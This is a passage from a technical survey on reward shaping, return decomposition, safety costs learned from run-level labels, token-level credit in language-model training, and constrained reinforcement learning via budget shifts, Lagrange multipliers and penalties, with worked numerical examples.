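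Forbes and colleagues' method, PBIM, converts bonuses into potentials without having to calculate any potential. It gives the bonuses as usual until the last step of the run, then subtracts all of them, adjusted for discounting. Suppose a run has three steps, γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first two. The bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 at the start. On the last step, PBIM subtracts 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35, which is also worth 1.9 at the start, so the bonuses add nothing to the run's return.

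This correction gives the final state a nonzero potential. Grześ's rule is sufficient but not necessary, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) derives a more general condition, which is that at every step, the expected value of what remains after the sum telescopes must not depend on the agent's current action. PBIM meets this condition because the remainder consists only of bonuses the agent has already collected.

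PBIM requires runs that end, and each bonus must depend only on what the agent has done so far. This excludes most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward a state for how much the agent's future actions could achieve from it. A more general version, generalised reward matching (GRM), lets the designer subtract each bonus earlier, but exactly once and not before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM includes every optimality-preserving potential for tasks that end. In two small environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, PBIM and GRM kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

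The corrections did much worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which agents need exploration bonuses to score consistently. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with an uncorrected bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

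| Method | Treatment of the bonus | Game score compared with the uncorrected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Subtracted at the end of the run | No points at all, in one run of each of two variants |
| GRM | Subtracted one step later | Lower for both variants (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031) |
| PIES | Reduced gradually to zero by the middle of training | Good at first, then lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPES | Adjusted only where it would change which actions look best, with the adjustments phased in | Higher (p = 0.038) |

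PBIM cancels bonuses with a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the run. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step run requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step. The agent trained with PBIM almost immediately became nearly certain of its actions and learned nothing further. PIES preserves the optimal policies by reducing the bonus to zero, but the agent's score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero.

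ADOPES is a version of ADOPS, which estimates the value of the game score and the value of the bonus separately. If an action is worse than the current policy by score alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough that the action still looks worse with the bonus included. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that it still looks at least as good. Total bonuses may therefore depend on the agent's actions, which no potential-based correction allows. This is consistent with the converse because the converse concerns a fixed bonus that must work in every environment, while ADOPS calculates its adjustments from values in one particular environment.

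In exchange, ADOPS needs stronger assumptions about learning. The value estimates must converge, and training must not settle on a policy if changing its action in a single state would make it strictly better. The evidence that ADOPES beats the uncorrected bonus is modest, since it comes from one game and Forbes and colleagues tested three versions of their method. All three clearly outperformed the earlier corrections.

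### Potentials over the learner's history

PBIM cancels its bonuses at the end of each run, but what the agent has learned by then remains useful in later runs. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) therefore define the potential over the learner's whole history h, including earlier runs. The shaping term is the potential after a step, multiplied by γ, minus the potential before it. They prove two results, each about a different property that this shaping preserves.

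Suppose a designer has a probability distribution over possible environments and wants to choose the learning algorithm that earns the most reward, on average, while it learns. A bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best algorithms if and only if it is a difference in potentials over histories. In a test by Lidayan and colleagues, one program trained another to choose between two levers over ten pulls. The levers paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever had paid out first. It sped up training, and the learner still reached the best strategy. When the researchers used that number directly as the bonus, the learner stuck too closely to the first lever that had paid out and never reached the best strategy.

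The other result covers ordinary training in a single environment and requires a bounded potential that never decreases. For any tolerance ε, after some point in training, every policy that is best under the shaped reward is within ε of the true optimum. The potential at the end of the run remains after the sum telescopes, and it can favour some policies. Because the potential is bounded and never decreases, its remaining rise eventually becomes smaller than ε, so it can't favour any policy by more than that. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

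Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the result with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. Their potential counts the different levers tried so far, so it stops changing once the agent has tried them all. With a bonus based on this potential, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding one. When the bonus was instead for variety in the last ten pulls, the agent could keep earning it indefinitely, and it kept switching away from the rewarding lever to do so.

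### What the guarantee leaves out

A potential that preserves the optimal policies may not help the agent find them. In the Mountain Car task, a car in a valley must first climb the slope opposite the goal to build up enough speed to reach it. When Lidayan and colleagues added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential preserved the optimal policies but didn't improve learning, possibly because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far helped the agent learn to reach the goal sooner.

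The ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the two-route example, the potentials are then 9 at the start, 10 on the short route and 8 on the long one. The first step earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 on the short route and 0.9 × 8 − 9 = −1.8 on the long one, so the agent can tell from the first reward which route is better. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers approximate them. For a grid where 80% of moves succeed and the rest go in a random direction, Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which sped up learning.

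The theorem also compares only finished policies, not how the agent behaves while learning them. Suppose the designer of the two-route example gives the short route a potential of 15 and leaves the other potentials at zero. Taking the short route now earns 13.5 on the first step and 10 − 15 = −5 on arrival, for the same return of 9 as before. An agent that hasn't yet learned about the −5 may take this route on almost every run, with a cost of 1 each time, when the budget is 0.5. The best policy within the budget is still p = 0.375, but the agent may exceed the budget while learning it.

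Shaping preserves any mistake in the original reward. If the reward omits the harm from collisions, no potential will make the fully trained agent avoid them. Suppose a designer tries to add a safety penalty by giving the edge of a cliff a potential of −10 and everywhere else zero. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 9 by moving to the edge and gains 10 by stepping back, which is worth 9 at the time of the approach. If the agent falls off and the run ends, it also gains 10, because the potential at the end is zero. The penalty therefore has no lasting effect on which policies are best.

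## Spreading a delayed reward or cost over time

Potential shaping adds hints but leaves the original reward in place. If that reward arrives 20 steps after the action that earned it, the learner still has to work out which action that was. Return decomposition moves the reward itself to earlier steps without changing each run's total. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed the method in *RUDDER* for tasks that end and have no discounting. They proved that two standard approaches handle delays badly. Temporal-difference learning, which updates each value estimate from the next one, can need exponentially many updates as the delay grows. In Monte Carlo learning, which averages the returns of complete runs, a single delayed reward can add noise to exponentially many estimates.

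### Same totals, same policies

Two decision processes are strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every complete sequence of states and actions has the same expected return in both. Because rewards do not affect the probability that a given policy produces a sequence, that probability is also the same in both. Averaging over sequences therefore gives every policy the same expected return in both processes, so the optimal policies are the same.

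The argument also proves that redistribution preserves the whole ranking of policies and, if the signal is a cost, the feasible set. A redistribution that keeps the actual total of each run also preserves rules about single runs, such as the one Low and colleagues use. Successor redistribution can break these rules. Under a redistribution that keeps each run's total, only rules that depend on partial sums, such as a cap on the cost so far, can give different results.

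Some redistributions help the learner more than others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call one optimal if, after any action, the expected sum of later rewards is zero. They prove that each step must then earn the change in expected return:

new reward at step t = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where Q is the action-value function for the original reward. In the two-route example without discounting, the first step would earn 10 on the short route and 8 on the long one, and the second step would earn nothing. The agent could then judge an action by its immediate reward. Such a redistribution is optimal only for the policy that defines Q, and its rewards generally depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so they are no longer Markov.

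### From predictions to rewards

Since Q is unknown, RUDDER trains a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads sequences, to predict a run's total reward from the steps so far. The new reward for each step is the change in that prediction. For example, if an agent picks up a key at step 3 and receives 10 for opening a door at step 4, the new reward at step 3 is the amount by which picking up the key changes the predicted total.

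| Step | Original reward | Prediction after the step | New reward | New minus original, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 0 + 1 | 0 |

The extra 1 at the end corrects the final prediction, which was 9 instead of 10. RUDDER adds it in an additional step after the run. With this correction, the totals match however poor the predictions are. But a network that always predicts zero would leave the entire reward at the end, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new signal is any easier to learn from.

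The network can also credit the wrong step. If the last state shows that the agent has the key, the network can predict the reward from that state alone and give no credit to the step where the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and reduce it by giving the network the changes between successive states.

One test of RUDDER used a grid task designed to be hard for potential shaping. A run lasts 20 moves, but only the first two matter. Moving up and then right loses 50 immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 and nothing later. Two versions of RUDDER needed 1,049 and 1,159 runs on average to reach 90% of the best return. The fastest of nine shaping variants needed 35,852, even though its potential came from RUDDER's redistribution. When the delay was only 6 steps, the fastest shaping variant needed about 4,000 runs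 and RUDDER needed about 1,000 or fewer.

The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. RUDDER's final score was higher than that of the same training algorithm without redistribution in 29 games and lower in 23. It did best in games with long delays, raising the score from 56 to 192 in *Bowling* and from 820 to 1,350 in *Venture*. In *Gopher* the score fell from about 103,000 to 23,000, and in *Hero* it halved, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to spurious redistributed rewards. The Atari version also had a safeguard that isn't covered by the theorem. It mixed the original and redistributed signals according to the network's accuracy, and ignored the redistributed signal if the final prediction was off by 20% or more of the largest possible error.

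Later methods mostly change how the shares are chosen. Randomised return decomposition, which Ren and others published in 2022, fits step rewards so that their sum over a random sample of steps predicts the return when scaled up. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) builds a graph of explanations for what happened in a run and, keeping the total reward the same, moves reward back to the events those explanations cite, which may have explanations of their own. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses a causal diagram to divide a weekly reward among the 12 decisions a health program makes each week about suggesting exercise.

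### Redistribution as shaping over histories

The last column of the table is a potential. Let rₜ be the original reward at step t, r′ₜ the new one and hₜ the history of the run up to and including step t. Define

Φ(hₜ) = (r′₁ − r₁) + … + (r′ₜ − rₜ)

Subtracting the previous running total gives

r′ₜ = rₜ + Φ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

which is potential shaping with γ = 1. The potential is zero before the first step because the sum is empty, and zero after the last because the totals match. Conversely, any potential over histories that is zero at both ends defines an exact redistribution. Exact redistribution is therefore a special case of shaping in which the state has been enlarged to include the whole history. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out the reverse inclusion, that shaping with a potential of zero at both ends is a kind of redistribution. The two descriptions are compatible because a potential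 over histories is far more flexible than one over the original states.

The derivation assumes that each new reward depends only on what has happened so far. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such redistributions causal. Without this property, learning can go wrong even if every run keeps its total reward. Suppose the agent's last action is either A, which makes the run worth 1, or B, which makes it worth 2. After the run ends, a program leaves A's reward on the last step but moves B's to the first step. Every run keeps its total, so B is still better. But many algorithms evaluate an action only by the rewards that follow it, so they assign 1 to A and 0 to B, and choose A.

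RUDDER's differences of predictions are causal, meaning that the reward for each step uses no information from later in the run. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two ways of attributing a prediction to individual steps that do use later information, but rejected them because they make the rewards noisier. The example shows that these two methods can also bias the choice of action. The exercise program uses observations made after each decision, so the guarantee depends on whether those observations come before the next decision.

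### Discounting and imperfect totals

Moving a reward or cost to a different step changes its discounted weight. Suppose γ = 0.9, steps are counted from 0, and a policy incurs a cost of 1 at step 10 on every run. That cost adds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to the policy's expected discounted cost. Moving it to step 1 raises this to 0.9, so a policy with no other costs would go from meeting a budget of 0.5 to exceeding it. To keep the discounted total the same, the designer would have to shrink the cost to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 when moving it.

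This gap affects the claim by Gelo and colleagues that redistributing stop labels is lossless. Their theorem compares undiscounted sums, but their constraint and their training algorithm discount costs, so the theorem doesn't show that the feasible set stays the same. The error is at least on the safe side if the predicted totals are never negative. Write Pₜ for the prediction after step t and C for the true cost, which arrives at the last step, T. The discounted sum of the redistributed costs is then

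(1 − γ)(P₀ + γP₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Pₜ₋₁) + γᵀC, with the predictions running up to step T − 1

The last term is the original discounted cost, and the others can only add to it. Any policy that meets the budget on the new costs also meets it on the old ones, but some good policies may no longer qualify.

A second gap opens when the designer leaves out the final correction. The redistributed rewards then add up to the network's last prediction, and the totals match only approximately, as in the summary of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026). Suppose each run's total is wrong by at most ε. Each policy's expected return J is then also wrong by at most ε. If π′ is best under the new reward J′ and π* under the original,

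J(π′) ≥ J′(π′) − ε ≥ J′(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε

The loss can reach 2ε, because the network may underestimate the best policy by ε and overestimate a worse one by ε. A policy's true expected cost is at most ε above its learned one, so a policy that appears to meet the budget d may have a true expected cost as high as d + ε. Training with a budget of d − ε removes this risk.

Tightening the budget lowers the return. In the two-route example with ε = 0.1, the budget drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If the learned costs are accurate, the best policy then takes the short route with probability 0.25, and its return falls from 7.875 to 7.65. If they are 0.1 too high, the probability falls to 0.125 and the return to 7.425. Also, ε has to bound the error on every run that the trained policy might produce, whereas a network's training error is usually an average over runs that other policies produced.

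### Step costs from labels on whole runs

Gelo and colleagues treat a yes-or-no label on a run as a numerical total of 0 or 1 and apply RUDDER, including the final correction. They trained policies on 5,000 recorded runs each of simulated highway driving and a robot arm reaching past a hazard, and report roughly five times fewer violations. The method also outperformed competing methods when they shifted the stop labels by up to 15 steps or flipped 20% of the safety labels. For each method, though, they tried five budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations. The results therefore show that redistribution can help find safer policies, but not whether a policy trained for a given budget stays within it. They also caution that the network learns which situations precede violations, not which actions cause them.

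Chirra and colleagues don't try to preserve a total. Their method, RLSF, assumes that every state-action pair is either safe or unsafe and that a segment of a run is labelled unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe pair. The exact likelihood of such labels multiplies many probabilities together, which makes training unstable on long segments. RLSF instead gives every pair the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the estimated probability that a pair is safe is

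(appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments)

and the pair gets a cost of 1 if this is below one half. A truly unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1. A harmless stretch of road that leads to a dangerous junction may appear in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, and it gets a cost of 1 too.

The learned cost can therefore be too high but never too low, and Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one. The proof requires labelled data on every state-action pair and a classifier that reaches its ideal solution. The guarantee is one-sided because the learned cost may rule out some, or even all, of the policies that are within budget on the true cost. To recover some of the lost return, Chirra and colleagues suggest raising the budget by a constant. This improved performance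 in one task, but the guarantee then holds only if the constant is no larger than the overestimate, which the designer doesn't know.

In experiments with simulated labels, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost in 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. In four of the 11 tasks, which had small obstacles, Chirra and colleagues labelled every step instead of giving one label per run, so those results don't test the decomposition. In one of these four, RLSF's average cost was 41.25, over the budget of 40. The algorithm that knew the true cost averaged slightly more, so even a correct cost signal doesn't guarantee that training will satisfy the constraint.

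RLSF needs to know the budget. Low and colleagues drop this requirement in TraCeS, which learns only from accept or reject labels. A network estimates the probability p̂ₜ that the run has not yet violated the unknown rule after step t. The cost of a step is the drop in the logarithm of this probability:

cost at step t = log p̂ₜ₋₁ − log p̂ₜ

These costs add up to −log p̂ for the whole run, so this is a return decomposition on a logarithmic scale. No cost is negative, because the model's probability cannot rise again after a violation.

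To make runs acceptable with probability at least 0.9, TraCeS requires the average total cost to be at most −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so meeting this budget ensures that the average predicted probability is at least 0.9. But a policy can reach that average and still exceed the budget. If 95% of runs have a predicted probability of 1 and the rest 0.01, the average is about 0.95, but the average cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, so TraCeS rejects the policy. Low and colleagues bound this gap but acknowledge that the bound can be very loose for long runs. Predicted probabilities also reflect real acceptability only if the network predicts labels well for the current policy, so they keep collecting labels during training.

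TraCeS kept average cost below the limit of 25 on all eight tasks in the main comparison, and RLSF, which was given the limit, did so on seven. TraCeS used fewer labelled runs on six of the eight. The constraint requires 90% of runs to stay below 25, which an average below 25 doesn't show. The learned costs peaked near the step where the true cumulative cost crossed the limit. The label changes at that step, but the costs that added up to the limit may have come much earlier.

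These benchmarks may make all such methods look better than they are. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compared yes-or-no labels with exact numerical costs for selecting safe recorded runs, using 200 labelled runs in each case, and found no benefit from the exact costs. One label on a run of 1,000 steps weakly labels 1,000 states, yet using just 1% of those states raised the unsafe share of the selected runs only from 0.29 to 0.35. The paper attributes this to a few simple features that separate safe from unsafe states in these environments. Run-level labels may be much less informative where safety depends on context, as in the example of the car leaving its lane.

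A designer can also avoid step costs. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, argue that step costs over- or underestimate the constraint at individual states, and instead train the agent to imitate good runs and avoid bad ones. Chirra and colleagues compared this approach with RLSF using learned safety information. In one navigation task, the imitation approach violated the constraint on 35% of steps, against 1.9% for RLSF. In a running task, it had no violations but earned about an eighth of RLSF's return.

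### Spreading a language model's score over tokens

Training a language model from human feedback poses the same problem. A reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives one score to a finished answer, which may contain hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words). *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each token. The weights add up to 1, and each token receives its weight times the score. This method needs almost no extra computation, and in three tests, including dialogue, it made training faster and more stable.

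Chan and colleagues claim that their method is potential shaping and so preserves the optimal policy. Their potential is the score times the sum of the weights so far. The shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, but both the score and the weights depend on the finished answer. The potential also ends at the full score instead of zero. In the basic version, which adds the token rewards to the original score, every total doubles. This halves the relative weight of any penalty for departing from a reference model, just as it would for an entropy bonus. A second version avoids this by spreading a share β of the score over the tokens and leaving 1 − β at the end, so the total stays equal to the original score.

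Both versions still have a problem because the attention weights depend on the finished answer. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is fixed, and the second can be either X, which gives a score of 1, or Y, which gives 1.5. The attention weights are 0.2 and 0.8 with X, and 0.8 and 0.2 with Y. If the whole score is spread over the tokens, the second token receives 0.8 for X and 0.3 for Y. An algorithm that credits each token only with rewards from that point on therefore learns to choose X, although Y gives the better answer. With β = 0.5 the two tie at 0.9, and a smaller β restores the correct order. Keeping a large part of the score at the end is therefore a useful precaution as well as a tuning choice.

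*RED* (2024) also derives token rewards from an existing reward model and claims the same optimal policy as ordinary training. It credits tokens but not whole reasoning steps, which limits its use in mathematics and programming. Another method, T-REG, needs no reward model. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the language model writes correct and incorrect solutions, and T-REG gives the most credit to the tokens whose probabilities differ most between them. The procedure doesn't require the credits to add up to the score, so the theorem on return-equivalent processes doesn't apply.

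Two methods from 2026 follow the theory more closely. *RREDCoT* divides a model's written reasoning into segments and gives each one the change in expected final reward, as RUDDER's optimality condition requires. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a small set of known correct answers is enough to estimate this expectation. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* assigns credit to the turns of a conversation in a similar way. Its potential is zero at the start and the end, there is no discounting, and the last turn receives the final reward minus the credit already given. In both cases, the model's input already contains the text so far, so a potential over histories is an ordinary potential over states, provided that the program computes it without using future information.

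## Rewriting a constraint as a budget shift, a penalty or a larger state

Return decomposition changes the timing of costs but not the constraint. Designers often also replace the constraint, because most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single reward and do not handle a separate budget. The new problem can be equivalent to the old one. It can also be stricter and reject some feasible policies, which may lower the return, or looser and admit some infeasible ones, which may allow unsafe behaviour.

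### Shifting the budget

The simplest approach is to shape only the reward. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) train a cart to move a pole past a hanging obstacle. The cart can do this only by letting the pole tip out of balance and passing underneath. They add a potential to the reward for reaching the target and leave the costs for collisions and falls unchanged, so the feasible set stays the same.

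If the cost itself is rare or late, a designer may want to add the potential there, by the same formula as for a reward. The sum telescopes as before, so if the potential is zero wherever runs end, the new expected cost is

C′(π) = C(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

This constant shift doesn't change how policies rank, but it can change which ones meet a fixed budget, so the budget must shift by the same amount. The constraint C(π) ≤ d is equivalent to C′(π) ≤ d − E[Φ(s₀)].

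Suppose the start in the two-route example has a potential of 0.4 and the other potentials are zero. The first step now costs 0.6 on the short route and −0.2 on the long one, so the expected cost is 0.8p − 0.2. If the budget stays at 0.5, the agent may take the short route with probability up to 0.875, at a true expected cost of 0.9. Lowering the budget to 0.1 restores the limit of p = 0.375. With a start potential of −0.4 instead and a budget of 0.5, no policy is feasible, because even the long route costs 0.6.

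Forgetting to shift the budget is most serious with the most useful potentials. A natural choice for Φ is an estimate of the cost still to come. For a policy that uses its whole budget, an accurate estimate at the start equals d, so a designer who forgets the shift doubles the budget.

### Limits on the running total

Some constraints apply throughout a run. A vehicle's fuel use, for instance, must never exceed what was in the tank. After the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, the shaped running total is

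true running total + γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(s₀)

Before the episode ends, the running total still includes the potential of the current state, so lowering the budget by a constant doesn't correct it. Suppose the long route has a potential of 0.5, the short route −0.6, and the start and the goal zero. On the long route, the running total is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 after the first step and returns to 0.2 on arrival. On the short route, it is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 after the first step and 1 on arrival. A monitor with a limit of 0.5 would stop the harmless route after the first step but wouldn't flag the costly one until arrival, when it is too late to intervene. To preserve the original limit d, the monitor has to compare the shaped total with a moving limit, d + γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(s₀).

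When costs are never negative, a limit on the final total of a run is also a limit at every moment, because a total that has crossed the limit can't fall back below it, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sauté RL*. Adding a potential can make costs negative, and the two limits are then no longer equivalent. A designer who plans to track a budget during the run should therefore use the original cost.

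### Weighting the cost with a Lagrange multiplier

The most common penalty subtracts the cost from the reward at every step, with a weight λ. A policy's score is then

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The constant λd doesn't affect which policy scores highest, but it makes scores comparable with returns. A feasible policy's score is at least its return, so the highest score can't be below the best feasible return. The dual problem is to choose the λ that minimises the highest score. In many optimisation problems, this minimum is still above the best feasible value, and the difference is called the duality gap.

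Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that constrained decision processes have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded, the agent can use any policy, and some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is surprising because expected return is not a concave function of the policy's probabilities. The proof instead describes each policy by its discounted visits to states and actions. Return and cost are both linear in these visits, and any mixture of two policies' visits can be produced by a single policy. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, so some straight line touches its curve at the chosen budget without crossing it, and the multiplier is the slope of that line.

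In the two-route example, the curve is a straight line up to a cost of 1. Taking the short route instead of the long one adds 1.8 to the return and 0.8 to the cost, so the slope is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25.

| Multiplier | Highest-scoring policies | Their expected cost | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p = 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2.25 | All | 0.2 to 1 | 7.875 |
| 2.5 | p = 0 | 0.2 | 7.95 |

The lowest value in the last column is 7.875, which equals the best feasible return. But at that multiplier, both routes have a penalised return of 6.75 (9 − 2.25 on the short route and 7.2 − 0.45 on the long one). The penalty therefore preserves the value of the constrained problem but not its set of acceptable policies, because every policy is optimal for the penalised reward, including p = 1, whose cost is twice the budget.

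*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is common. With the right multiplier, the best feasible policies always maximise the penalised reward. But a penalised problem is an ordinary decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained problem often has only randomised ones. In those cases, some policies that aren't best feasible also maximise the penalised reward, so it can't be used to tell them apart from the ones that are.

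In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much as possible in a hall between them. From the hall it must enter a room, and from a room it may stay or go back. Choosing at random between the two options each time gives exactly a third everywhere, which is optimal. If the constraints are replaced by rewards of 1 for each step in the hall and λ₁ and λ₂ for each step in the respective rooms, no choice of λ₁ and λ₂ makes the required behaviour the only optimum. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the hall at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot settles in that room for good. If both equal 1, all behaviour earns the same.

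The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities are known, or at least fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is no longer zero because the probabilities are uncertain and the policy has to satisfy the constraint in the worst case. Even without a gap, the right multiplier depends on the environment, so a designer can't assume that the same multiplier will work in a new environment.

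### Recovering the policy

Algorithms usually adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when the cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under. After each run in the two-route example, the update would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost of the run − 0.5))

where η is a step size. Below 2.25 the agent takes the short route, and λ rises by 0.5η per run. Above 2.25 it takes the long route, and λ falls by 0.3η. The multiplier settles into a pattern of three rises for every five falls, so the agent takes the short route in three runs out of eight. The long-run average is exactly right, yet at no point does the agent have the policy p = 0.375. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one that always takes the short route or one that never does.

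Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of the multipliers, and after training, the program keeps updating them from the costs it observes. The theorem requires that some policy satisfy every constraint with a margin, that the signals be bounded, and that the cost measurements be unbiased estimates of each policy's long-run average. A variant replaces the last assumption with sufficiently long measurement periods. The agent's behaviour then satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability 1, and its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best, where B bounds the difference between a measurement and its limit.

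In the larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. However, the guarantee does not cover short periods. If the multiplier starts at zero and η = 0.1, the agent in the two-route example takes the short route about 45 times in a row before λ reaches 2.25, exceeding its budget by a total of 22.5. Reducing η to 0.01 tightens the bound on lost reward from 0.0125 to 0.00125 per run, but the agent then takes the short route ten times as many times before λ reaches 2.25. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether later caution can make up for earlier harm.

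A designer who needs a fixed policy can store all the policies from training and pick one at random for each run. This gives p = 0.375 in the example once the early policies make up a negligible share. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this is impractical for neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their policies, and the designer would have to keep every network. An entropy bonus can also break the tie. With β = 1 and a multiplier of about 2.89, the agent's only optimal policy is p = 0.375. But in larger problems, the bonus also changes which policy is best.

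### Penalising only the excess

A Lagrange multiplier charges for all costs, including those within the budget. An exact penalty charges only for the excess:

J(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d)

Zero duality gap gives a short proof that the penalty works. Let J* be the best feasible return and λ* the optimal multiplier. No policy scores above J* when the multiplier is λ*, so J(π) ≤ J* + λ*(C(π) − d) for every π. If π is over budget and κ is larger than λ*, subtracting the penalty leaves less than J*. Policies within the budget incur no penalty and score at most J*, so the highest-scoring policies are exactly the best feasible ones.

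*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds a training algorithm on this idea and states that the two problems have the same solutions if κ ≥ λ*. The two-route example is a counterexample when κ = λ* = 2.25. Each extra unit of cost then adds 2.25 to the return and 2.25 to the penalty, so every policy from p = 0.375 to p = 1 is optimal for the penalized problem. With κ = 3, only p = 0.375 is optimal.

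The penalty needs its sharp corner at the budget because, as *CSPO* explains, smooth penalties generally match the constrained problem only as their weight goes to infinity. If the penalty in the example is ρ times the square of the excess, the best policy exceeds the budget by 1.125/ρ, which gives an expected cost of about 0.61 when ρ is 10 and about 0.51 when ρ is 100. Very large weights make training noisy and can lead to overly cautious behaviour.

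An exact penalty applies to a policy's expected cost, so a designer can't turn it into a reward for each step. Penalizing each run for its own excess is a different problem. The short route's cost exceeds 0.5 by 0.5 on every run and the long route's cost never exceeds 0.5, so the agent always takes the short route if κ is below 3.6 and always takes the long route if κ is above 3.6.

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024) penalizes whole runs in this way. The method adds the cost so far to the state and, once a run exceeds the budget, subtracts λ times the run's total cost from its return. Jiang, Mai and colleagues prove that above a certain λ, any optimal policy satisfies the original limit on expected cost. In the two-route example, their bound is λ = 6, but any λ above 1.8 makes the agent take the long route. The new problem is then stricter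 than the original, and the agent's return is 7.2 instead of 7.875.

Their illustration has two paths with a return of 8 and a cost of 5, one path with a return of 3 and a cost of 3, and a budget of 4. Each path must have a probability of at least 0.1. Their penalty produces a feasible policy once λ reaches 1.1, while a Lagrangian penalty needs 2.6. But both methods end with the same policy, which earns 4, although a policy that takes a costly path half the time would stay within the budget and earn 5.5. The smaller weight therefore makes a feasible policy easier to find but doesn't increase its return. If the penalty covers only the excess, Jiang and colleagues prove that each λ corresponds to a limit on the expected excess. The designer can't choose that limit directly and has to train the policy to find out which limit a given λ produces.

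### Penalising failure itself

Penalties are more reliable when the constraint is absolute, such as never entering a failure state. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) considers the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Within this set, the only constraint is to stay in it, and a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the optimal policy safe. Any larger penalty has the same optimum in theory, but in practice very large penalties can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, so the paper recommends the smallest one that suffices.

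In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) consider policies that stay in a set of safe states with probability 1. They prove that if any such policy exists, the designer can change the reward so that its highest return equals the best return among these policies, and that a deterministic policy attains it. The theorem doesn't extend to requirements that something must eventually happen. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for each step in a workshop and nothing after it leaves, but must eventually reach a charger outside. Leaving later always earns more, but never leaving breaks the rule, so there is no best policy. The designer has to accept a nearly best one. With γ = 0.9, leaving after 44 steps comes within 0.1 of the unattainable maximum of 10. Zeitler and colleagues prove that nearly best policies exist whenever the requirement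 can be met, and that a computer can find them in polynomial time.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues turn a limit on the total cost of a run into an absolute constraint of this kind. They add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes by

z′ = (z − c)/γ

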